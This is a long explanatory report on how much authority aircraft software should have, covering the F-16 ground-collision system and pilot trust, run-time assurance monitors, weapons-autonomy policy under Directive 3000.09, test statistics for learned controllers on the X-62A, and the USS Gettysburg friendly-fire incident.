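| Release flares | A few seconds | No | Small while stocks last | Some evidence of a missile | Act alone |
| Pull up from terrain | A second or two | Usually | A spoiled attack | Accurate position and height | Act alone, with an override |
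| Leave the planned route to avoid a radar | Perhaps a minute | Usually | A delayed mission | Probable type and location | Act unless vetoed |
| Fire at an aircraft | Seconds or minutes | Rarely | A wrongful death | Reliable identity | Recommend |

The level of autonomy can also change during a flight. An aircraft with few flares left might ask before releasing them, and one with doubtful altitude data should no longer pull up automatically. Firing at an aircraft that is about to shoot is the hardest case, because there is very little time and a mistake could kill a friendly crew.

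### A five-second budget

A missile 5 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 metres per second arrives in five seconds. If the pilot spends three seconds checking the warning, two remain. The time available for a check is

distance ÷ closing speed − time to detect the missile − time the defence needs to work.

If detection takes one second and the defence needs 1.5, the pilot has 2.5 seconds, so a three-second check is too long. At 20 kilometres the pilot would have 17.5 seconds.

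Even when there is time for a check, the delay may do more harm than the check prevents. Suppose a three-second delay reduces the chance that flares work from 80 to 50 per cent. In the earlier flare example, 1 per cent of warnings were real and losing the aircraft was 1,000 times as bad as a wasted release. If a wasted release counts as 1 unit of harm, the delay adds 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 3 units per warning. A perfect check would prevent only 0.99 units per warning by avoiding needless releases, so the software should release the flares at once.

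The pilot should, however, check before the aircraft fires at a contact with a 90 per cent chance of being hostile. Suppose a missed enemy counts as a harm of 1, a mistaken shot counts as 20, and the delay has a 30 per cent chance of causing a hostile contact to be missed. The delay then adds an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, while a check that stops half of the mistaken shots prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or 1. This does not apply if the contact is about to fire and missing it would do much more harm than 1.

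Software could ask for consent when there is time and act alone when there isn't. An enemy who learned of this rule could try to get the software to act alone by making false threats appear suddenly at close range.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) already acts without asking the pilot. It is designed to prevent crashes in which an undamaged aircraft is flown into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

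Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that warnings had not solved the problem. Pilots switched off systems that gave too many needless warnings, and an unconscious or disoriented pilot could not respond to a correct one. A Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite many warning systems. It concluded that fighters could meet the Pentagon's goal of halving accidents only with automatic recovery.

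Development had begun in 1984 with a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. In the early 1990s, engineers added a digital terrain map. The system now works in five steps:

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft over the terrain map.
2. It projects the aircraft's path forward.
3. It takes a profile of the nearby ground from the map, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
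4. It compares the path with the profile, using a model of how the F-16 would fly an escape.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just miss the ground. Earlier designs defined a nuisance by height instead of time.

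For example, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second descends at 100 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres, so the aircraft loses about 135 metres before it levels out, ignoring the time needed to roll. In 1.5 seconds of diving before the pull-up, it descends another 150 metres. The system should therefore start the pull-up between 285 and 135 metres above flat ground.

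The combined error from the navigation, terrain map and aircraft model has to fit within those 1.5 seconds. A 50-metre height error uses a third of the 150-metre margin in the steep dive. In a 6-degree descent at the same speed, the margin is about 31 metres, so the same error would make the system pull up too early or too late.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS as well as the terrain database, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. If the aircraft loses GPS and its position drifts 185 metres sideways, as in the earlier jamming example, the ground height can be wrong by about 107 metres on a 30-degree slope. That error would use most of the margin even in the steep dive.

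Because not causing harm ranks above preventing collisions, the ground collision avoidance system does not intervene if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that a pull-up based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. But the pilot then loses the protection, possibly when bad attitude data are also disorienting them. Lockheed Martin notes that the pilot can override the system.

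### What test pilots thought

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* reports a survey and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. Their trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also trusted it more because they had seen it work and because its pull-up resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as a pull-up approaches, so pilots can tell when the system is about to act.

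*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) describes the interviews in more detail. Eleven pilots drew their trust against the system's capability on a graph. They tended to start with too little trust and ended slightly below the ideal line. Most were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. Twelve of 15 engineers surveyed by Niedober and colleagues chose the same level.

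Some pilots thought their colleagues needed the system but that they themselves did not. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. The arrowheads could encourage lower flying by showing how close a pilot can get to the ground. The pilots disagreed about whether the display should show the arrowheads by default.

Koltai and colleagues warn that people who help develop and test a system may view it too favourably. Pilots in ordinary squadrons were a better test of whether others would accept it.

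### Three years in the squadrons

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises a field study of F-16 pilots that ran from 2015 to 2018.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate. It probably means the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic pull-up, because he links its rise to growing direct experience.

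In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors caused uncertainty. Some units flew with it off, and pilots also turned it off in formation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots who trusted the system tended to attribute its faults to hardware. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, pilots said that an activation did not damage their reputation. Fear of embarrassment would have given pilots a reason to switch the system off.

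Lyons calls a video of a student's rescue the tipping point in the second year. Lockheed Martin describes such a video, in which a student lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to roll the F-16 upright and pull it up, and the student then woke and pulled harder. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base later met a trainee from an allied country who had survived a similar blackout.

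One rescue is weak evidence that a system is highly reliable. It multiplies the odds that the system works 98 per cent of the time, rather than 80 per cent, by only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. For a pilot who doubts that the system can work at all, a rescue is much stronger evidence that it can.

Besides seeing the video, pilots learned more about the system, and instructors had them practise with PARS, a control that lets the pilot trigger the recovery manoeuvre. There was no comparison group of pilots who had not seen the video, so nobody can separate its effect from that of training. The number of participants also fell each year, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to take part.

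Complaints about a new kind of nuisance activation grew in the second year, and a fix was still pending in the third. But pilots had other reasons to keep the system on. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found that perceived usefulness was strongly related to use. Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, quotes a safety engineer who had watched pilots go from resisting the idea to asking when they could have the system.

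### Counting the saves

The newest public count is from December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so either the system saved no more F-16s after that or the public count is out of date.

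In November 2022, the Air Force's safety office credited the system with saving 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people, according to Cremedas. Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 cases. On the F-22, the system enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain, and the company lacked the data for its usual analysis.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an undisputed save. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot banked to 135 degrees and began diving at about 600 miles an hour. The aircraft's automatic recovery system took over and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. A 2016 case is disputed because the pilot recovered without an automatic pull-up after an alert sounded at 1,540 feet over water. The safety office counted it as a save because the pilot had been unaware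 of the descent.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this type, but a count of saves cannot confirm that. Investigators would also need the number of crashes it failed to prevent. To judge how much it interferes with pilots, they would need the number of needless pull-ups. Customers are evidently convinced, since Israel is buying the system for its F-16s and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

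### From terrain to missiles

The case for letting software act alone is strongest when the pilot may be unconscious. That argument applies to missile defence as well as to avoiding terrain, and both need to limit nuisance activations. But avoiding terrain is a different problem, because engineers can map the ground before the flight and it doesn't change in response to the system.

Other aircraft are an intermediate case because they can move, but normally neither pilot wants to collide. Air Combat Command describes a related system that automatically avoids midair collisions.

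An enemy may deliberately trigger the automatic defence to use up an aircraft's flares. If the aircraft carries 60 flares and releases four at every warning, 15 convincing false launches will leave it with none. Designers could require the pilot's consent after several releases with no confirmed missile, but this could delay the response if the next warning is real.

A standard escape manoeuvre has a similar weakness, because an enemy could design a missile to anticipate it. Varying the manoeuvre would make it harder to exploit but also harder for the pilot to recognise as intentional. Pilots trusted the F-16's pull-up partly because it was familiar.

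Threat response is also harder to test, because the test pilots could fly towards a mountain and turn away, but nobody can safely do the same with live missiles. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that software on an experimental jet evaded a simulated missile. That supports further work on automatic evasion, but evasion does not require the software to decide whom to kill.

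The success of Auto GCAS is therefore a fairly good argument for automatic flares, a weaker one for automatic evasion, and almost no argument for automatic firing, which depends on identifying the target.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network, by adding a simpler, verified monitor that can override it. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. In Auto GCAS, for example, the complex controller is the human pilot.

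The monitor needs a backup manoeuvre that engineers have shown to be safe. At each step, it predicts where the controller's next command would take the aircraft. If the backup could still save the aircraft from there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it starts the backup at once.

In the 30-degree dive, the backup pull-up needs 135 metres, and the aircraft descends 10 metres between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. The monitor can wait at 150 metres, because the aircraft will still be at 140 at the next check, but it must act at 140 because the aircraft would be at 130 by the check after that. If the altitude reads 50 metres too high, the monitor will act at a true height of only 90 metres and the aircraft will crash, even if the monitor's software has been verified.

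Designers also have to decide when the monitor should return control. The F-35 crash at Hill showed that repeated switching can cause a loss of control, so the monitor may need to keep control until the aircraft has been safe for some time.

For weapons, a monitor could check that the operator's approval is recent, that the target is inside the assigned area and that the aircraft has not exceeded its permitted number of shots. It cannot verify that the target is an enemy. If approval is missing, it falls back to holding fire, which might let an attacker reach a friendly aircraft.

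### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

In February 2026, the US Air Force's two current designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, were still prototypes awaiting a possible production award, AIAA reported. Public reports from that year describe test flights and weapons integration, but none describes permission for the aircraft to choose and attack targets alone.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) describes YFQ-42A flights with mission software called Sidekick. General Atomics had already demonstrated automatic takeoffs and landings with separate flight software. Keeping the flight and mission software separate makes it possible to let the aircraft fly itself without letting it decide when to shoot. The Air Force Safety Center announced in February that the programme had begun weapons integration testing,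 which covers whether an aircraft can carry and release weapons but not what authority it has to use them.

Bad inputs can also cause autonomous flight to fail. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and a joint review by the Air Force and the manufacturer blamed an autopilot error involving weight and centre of gravity. A safety monitor using the same figures could have had the same error.

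In 2024, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, promised human oversight whenever AI-controlled aircraft used weapons. Oversight might mean that a person must approve every shot, or only that a person can stop one. In the Australian MQ-28 trial, an operator in another aircraft authorised the shot.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on this question is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

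The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also stay within the time, area and other limits the commander intends and, if they cannot, stop the engagement or seek further human input.

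Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some supervised defences are exempt, including those that protect a crewed aircraft from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

A collaborative combat aircraft that fires only at a target its operator has chosen would normally count as semi-autonomous. If it loses its link, it must not select a new target by itself. This rule does not protect against a bad track. If the display labels a friendly aircraft hostile and the operator selects it, the weapon can meet the definition and still attack the wrong target.

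### The dispute over delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that requiring approval can stop a defence from working. In the five-second example, a pilot who needs three seconds has almost no time left to act. If an enemy jams the link to an uncrewed aircraft, the operator may be unable to approve anything. The US government has also argued at United Nations talks that autonomy can reduce civilian harm, for example by helping to identify targets better.

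Critics reply that a short deadline also leaves the software less time to gather evidence. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew to lose, so its commanders can sometimes wait. The United States has similarly listed less need for immediate fire in self-defence as a possible benefit of uncrewed systems. Waiting is harder to justify when the uncrewed aircraft is protecting a crewed one.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued for binding limits on autonomous weapons. It objects that the user activates such a weapon without choosing the specific target or knowing exactly when and where it will strike. The laws of war require people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and circumstances can change after activation. The ICRC also considers it ethically unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

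The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the area, duration and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time. In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

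The United States has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law already governs these weapons. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible standard because the human involvement needed varies with the weapon and the situation. The ICRC responds that states interpret existing law differently and that new rules would make the limits clear. Its proposals would still allow tightly limited defences against incoming missiles.

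Those proposals are harder to apply to an uncrewed aircraft that chooses which fighters to attack. A fighter is a military object by nature, so the proposed ban on targeting people might not apply, even though there is a person inside. But an operator would still have to supervise the attack and be able to stop it, and airliners nearby could rule out the attack. Under the Pentagon's directive, officials could approve the same aircraft after review if it met the requirements for testing and human judgement.

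## Testing the system before release and checking it in service

Before commanders give an aircraft authority to act, they need evidence of how often it makes mistakes. Testers collect that evidence in stages, starting with tests that are cheap and safe enough to repeat thousands of times and moving on to slower tests that are more like combat.

### Seven stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
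|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay recorded data | Whether new software interprets past flights better than the old version | What would have happened next if the software had acted differently |
| 2. Simulate | Behaviour in thousands of situations, including fatal ones | The effect of anything the simulation leaves out |
| 3. Inject faults | The response to every failure on the testers' list | The response to failures nobody thought of |
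| 4. Test with hardware in the loop | Whether the real computers keep up | The effects of real air, weather and radio signals |
| 5. Fly with a safety pilot | How the whole aircraft behaves in the air | Rare failures, and what would have followed each takeover |
| 6. Run trials with ordinary crews | Whether typical pilots use the system well | Rare failures, and an enemy's real tactics |
| 7. Monitor in service | Rare failures and new conditions | Errors that nobody notices |

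Replay suits software that only interprets data, such as a classifier. It is less useful for software that flies the aircraft. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording contains only what the sensors detected after the right turn.

Injecting a fault means deliberately feeding the system an error, such as an airspeed reading that freezes. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the aircraft's real computers run the software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. This can expose timing problems. For example, a program that takes 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer might take 25 on the aircraft's processor, which is too slow if the program must issue a command every 20 milliseconds.

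When engineers correct a fault found in a late stage of testing, they have to repeat the earlier stages on the new version, because the correction may have broken something else.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

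(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean flights, the bound is 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean flights, which would take 60 years at two flights a day, 250 days a year.

A mediocre system can have a clean record by luck. One that fails on average once in 200 flights has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. A single failure in 300 flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 474 flights in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent. They cannot drop the failure from the record after fixing the fault, because the corrected software is a new version that has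 not yet flown.

The rule also holds only if the flights resemble those the system will make in service. If only 30 of the 300 flights were in cloud, the bound for flights in cloud is about 10 per cent. If all 300 used the same mission data file, they count as only one test of whether such files are reliable.

### Simulated flights and rare combinations

A million simulated flights without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for simulated flights. If 1 per cent of real flights involve something that the simulation leaves out, the system might fail on all of those flights, so the bound for real flights is still about 1 per cent, and running ten million more simulations would not lower it. Testers therefore use real flights partly to check the simulator, by predicting each flight and comparing the prediction with what happened.

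Simulation is most valuable for testing combinations of faults. Once engineers have fixed the failures that a single fault can trigger, most of the remaining failures require two or more faults at once. In an invented example, an aircraft has 20 possible faults, each present on one flight in 100. If the faults are independent, each pair occurs together on one flight in 10,000. If ten of the 190 possible pairs cause a loss of control, the aircraft will be lost about once in 1,000 flights. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of those ten pairs would occur in 300 test flights, but testers could inject all 190 pairs in a simulator within days.

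Order and timing matter as well. The F-35 crash at Hill required several switches between data sources within three seconds. If such a sequence occurs once in 600,000 flight hours, a 1,000-hour test programme has about a 1 in 600 chance of encountering it. Testing each of the 190 pairs in both orders, with ten different delays, takes 3,800 runs.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing and fuzz testing. Combinatorial testing systematically covers the interactions between inputs, and fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs. Fuzz testing can find failures that testers did not anticipate, but it does not estimate how often they will occur in service.

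### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. For years it imitated the handling of other aircraft, until the school reworked it to test AI programs that fly the aircraft in real time.

According to AFRL, the first 12 tests with AI agents on the X-62 VISTA took place on 1–16 December 2022. The agents flew fighter manoeuvres against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. A tester told ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, that there were no major problems but that some results differed from the simulations. The aircraft later flew the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI agent, Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*.

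Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agent trained for hours on what the company describes as billions of simulated missions, according to The Aviationist (2026). Students at the school then flew it through more than 100 test points, and Defence Industry Europe reports that the skills it learned in simulation carried over consistently to flight. The students also assessed software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, a comparison that matters more than the number of simulated missions.

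The newest results, from April 2026, come from a test programme called HAVE HEAT, in which an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer its aircraft towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) both report 27 intercepts in eight flights. These flights were a harder test of the inputs than a simulated opponent, because real sensor data contain noise and gaps.

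Even if the agent never failed, 27 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. Intercepts on the same flight share weather and sensor settings, so they are not fully independent. Counting the eight flights as the trials instead raises the bound to about 31 per cent. Steering towards a target also doesn't test whether the software can tell an enemy from a friend.

### Safety limits on the X-62A

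Before a learned controller flies, engineers need to know what will stop it from acting dangerously. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes precautions for a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. The two aircraft would stay far enough apart for a safety pilot to recover, a separate monitor would prevent collisions, and the team would simulate every scenario before flying it.

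Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a limiter that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. The monitor described in the previous section switches to its backup manoeuvre all at once, but this one blends the backup in gradually. It constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin *h* to any limit along the way. The command it sends is

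(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

The constant β determines how early the backup begins to take effect. If β is set so that λ is 0.5 at a margin of 10 seconds, λ will be 0.25 at 20 seconds and 1 when no margin is left. The pilot therefore keeps some control until the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region.

A human pilot flew 14 test points in five flights and tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the force on the pilot. The altitude limits held. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, although the simplified model of the aircraft predicted no overshoot. The overshoot did no harm, but the same kind of modelling error could matter if a limit were set close to the aircraft's structural strength. The model also ignores wind.

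These flights don't show how well the limiter would contain a learned controller, which may give commands that no human pilot would. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a second programme in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by the user. Engineers in that programme also installed an agent from an outside developer.

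The teams finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months. Kohler does not explain which tests a software change had to pass before the next flight, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully the Air Force cleared those changes. The next upgrade will add a radar and modern data links, which could allow tests of agents that rely on fused tracks.

Flights on a single aircraft provide little statistical evidence. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, argues that X-62A testing is too slow and expensive to support plans for more than 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft. It offers a new simulation environment instead, which would have to pass the same checks against real flights.

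### How testers' trust changed

Safety pilots also affect the test results because they decide when to take over. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a two-seat light aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Its developer, the Canadian company Ribbit, collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings and rated their trust from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they had needed to leave the automation in control. In the study's model, people intervene when their trust falls below that level.

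| Phase | Trust needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Pilots sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
| Takeoff | Rising | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and any sudden nose-down movement caused distrust, even when it was safe |
| En route | Lower and steady | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
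| Landing | Highest | The need for trust rose fastest, then fell once the aircraft left the runway |

Pilots also accepted larger and faster test movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Testers who count every takeover as a software failure would therefore overstate the failure rate during taxi. Early takeovers can also hide failures, since nobody sees what the software would have done next. Recording the reason for each takeover and simulating the flight from that point would help with both problems.

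The five people in the study rated their feelings afterwards, while watching video of their own behaviour, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they felt at the time. Most of the people who wrote the paper worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues present it as a working paper and plan studies that measure trust directly.

### Pentagon guidance on testing AI

The Pentagon's guidance follows roughly the same order as the seven stages. For developmental testing, which comes first, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense, 2025) recommends examining calibrated trust, unexpected behaviour and teamwork between people and machines. A second guidebook, on autonomous systems, adds run-time assurance, continuous testing and deliberate attacks (Department of Defense, September 2025).

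For operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires testers to keep a set of test data, including both familiar and unfamiliar examples, that the developers never see. Secrecy matters because developers can tune software to a test without meaning to. If they try 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, on the same 100 cases, the best will score about 87 per cent by luck alone.

Testers must also check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. After release, the programme needs a plan for detecting changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. Testers must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance drops.

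The manual has two large gaps. It sets no minimum number of trials, so each programme must decide how low a failure rate to demonstrate. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods mature. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train controllers that fly aircraft, so the manual's procedures may not apply to some of the systems that most need them.

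### The operational test office in 2026

DOT&E, the office that oversees this testing, has far fewer people than when it wrote the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to functions he called redundant and estimated they would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

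*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and a halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO's staffing table shows the air warfare branch falling from 14 civilian posts to four, then recovering to six by January 2026. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been cancelled or merged.

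The office's staff told GAO that weapons might now reach the forces with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying so, but Breaking Defense also reports a loss of expertise in electronic warfare, which matters directly for judging threat identification. GAO found that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

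On 30 July 2026, the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the department's concern that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires publication. Adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, so withholding future ones would protect secrets more than removing old ones does. It would also leave the public without the main independent source on problems such as the F-35's duplicate tracks.

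### An in-service checklist

A fleet in service can supply evidence that no test programme could, because it flies many more hours. For instance, 400 aircraft that each fly 250 hours a year fly 100,000 hours in total. If no failures occur in that time, engineers can put an upper limit of 3 per 100,000 hours on the failure rate. This works only if somebody records every failure. A squadron and its engineers could check five things every month.

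1. **Logged disagreements.** The aircraft should automatically record each time two sensors, two aircraft, or the pilot and the software disagree about a contact. Analysts then establish who was right where they can. They should also review a random sample of cases in which everyone agreed, because shared errors cause no disagreement.
2. **False-alarm rate by region.** A fleet-wide average can hide a local problem. If a region normally produces two false alarms a month, seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 220 months. With 50 regions, however, chance alone would produce such a month somewhere about every four or five months, so the first response should be to investigate, not to change the threshold.
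3. **Equipment status.** Each record needs the state of the sensors, data links and IFF at the time, including resets and periods of jamming. Without it, analysts may blame the software for a broken antenna.
4. **Mission-data age.** The squadron should know when engineers last updated the file, which region it covers and which newly discovered emitters it lacks.
5. **Retesting after each software change.** Engineers should replay the recorded flights, repeat the injected faults and fly a sample of missions before release. Old flight hours count towards the new version's record only where engineers can show that the change does not affect the result. They should also test the return to the previous version, since it may not be able to read the newest mission data.

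## Investigating a misidentification and deciding whether to rely on the system again

A monthly log can show that the false-alarm rate is rising, but investigators have to reconstruct a crew's decision to learn why they fired on a friendly aircraft. The right repair depends on where that decision went wrong. Retraining does little if the display was wrong, and a new antenna does nothing if the crew misread a working display.

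### Reconstructing the decision

Investigators should copy the recordings before anyone restarts the computers or updates the software, and then put every record on one clock. Published accounts differ by about half an hour on when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets in December 2024. Air Force Times puts the missile launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time, or about 2:25 a.m. in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot saw the missile shortly before 2 a.m. local time. An investigator who mixed records from two clocks that differed this much could place a warning after the shot when it came before.

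Four questions then lead from the sensors to the people.

1. **What did each sensor report?** This includes sensors that reported nothing, and whether they were able to report anything at the time.
2. **What did each screen display?** Two people in the same room may have different labels for the same contact in front of them.
3. **What did each person know about faults?** An entry in a maintenance log is no use to an operator who never heard about it.
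4. **Where was the contrary evidence, and where did it stop?** Somebody often had the fact that would have prevented the shot.

The answers separate three kinds of failure. If a sensor's report differs from the truth, the data were wrong. If the report was right but the screen was wrong, the processing failed. If the screen was right and the crew believed something else, they misread correct data. Missing data complicate this, because a blank can mean that nothing is there or that the equipment has failed.

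Witnesses should give their accounts before they see the replay, since it's hard to remember being unsure once you know the answer. Where accounts conflict, investigators have to resolve them or state that they can't. GAO criticised an Army inquiry into a Gulf War incident involving American engineers on the ground because neither investigating officer tried to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire. Return fire would have given the attackers some reason to think they faced an enemy, so the judgement of their conduct partly depended on whether there was any.

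### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December, Zulu time, carrier aircraft struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles. As the aircraft returned, Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets. The first jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft, and its crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

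The Navy released a 152-page investigation report in December 2025, with many of its conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times and TWZ quote the report at length, and their articles together answer most of the four questions.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The planned strikes launch |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later in the evening | Commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships, after an earlier Houthi response than they expected |
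| As the jets return | The watch changes in Gettysburg's combat information centre, and a helicopter lands on the ship |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires both missiles, and a voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us" |
| The next five minutes, nearly | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

Several sources of evidence had failed or weakened by the time the jets approached.

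| Source | Its condition | What the crew had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the screen and Mode 5 replies that never appeared | Two jets labelled "unknown", and no warning that IFF was faulty |
| Link 16 | Degraded for weeks, with repeated outages and a fault affecting friendly aircraft's reports of their own positions | A belief that the link was working |
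| Ship's radar | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots | Less time to watch the jets approach |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A problem with its own radar | A weaker second opinion |
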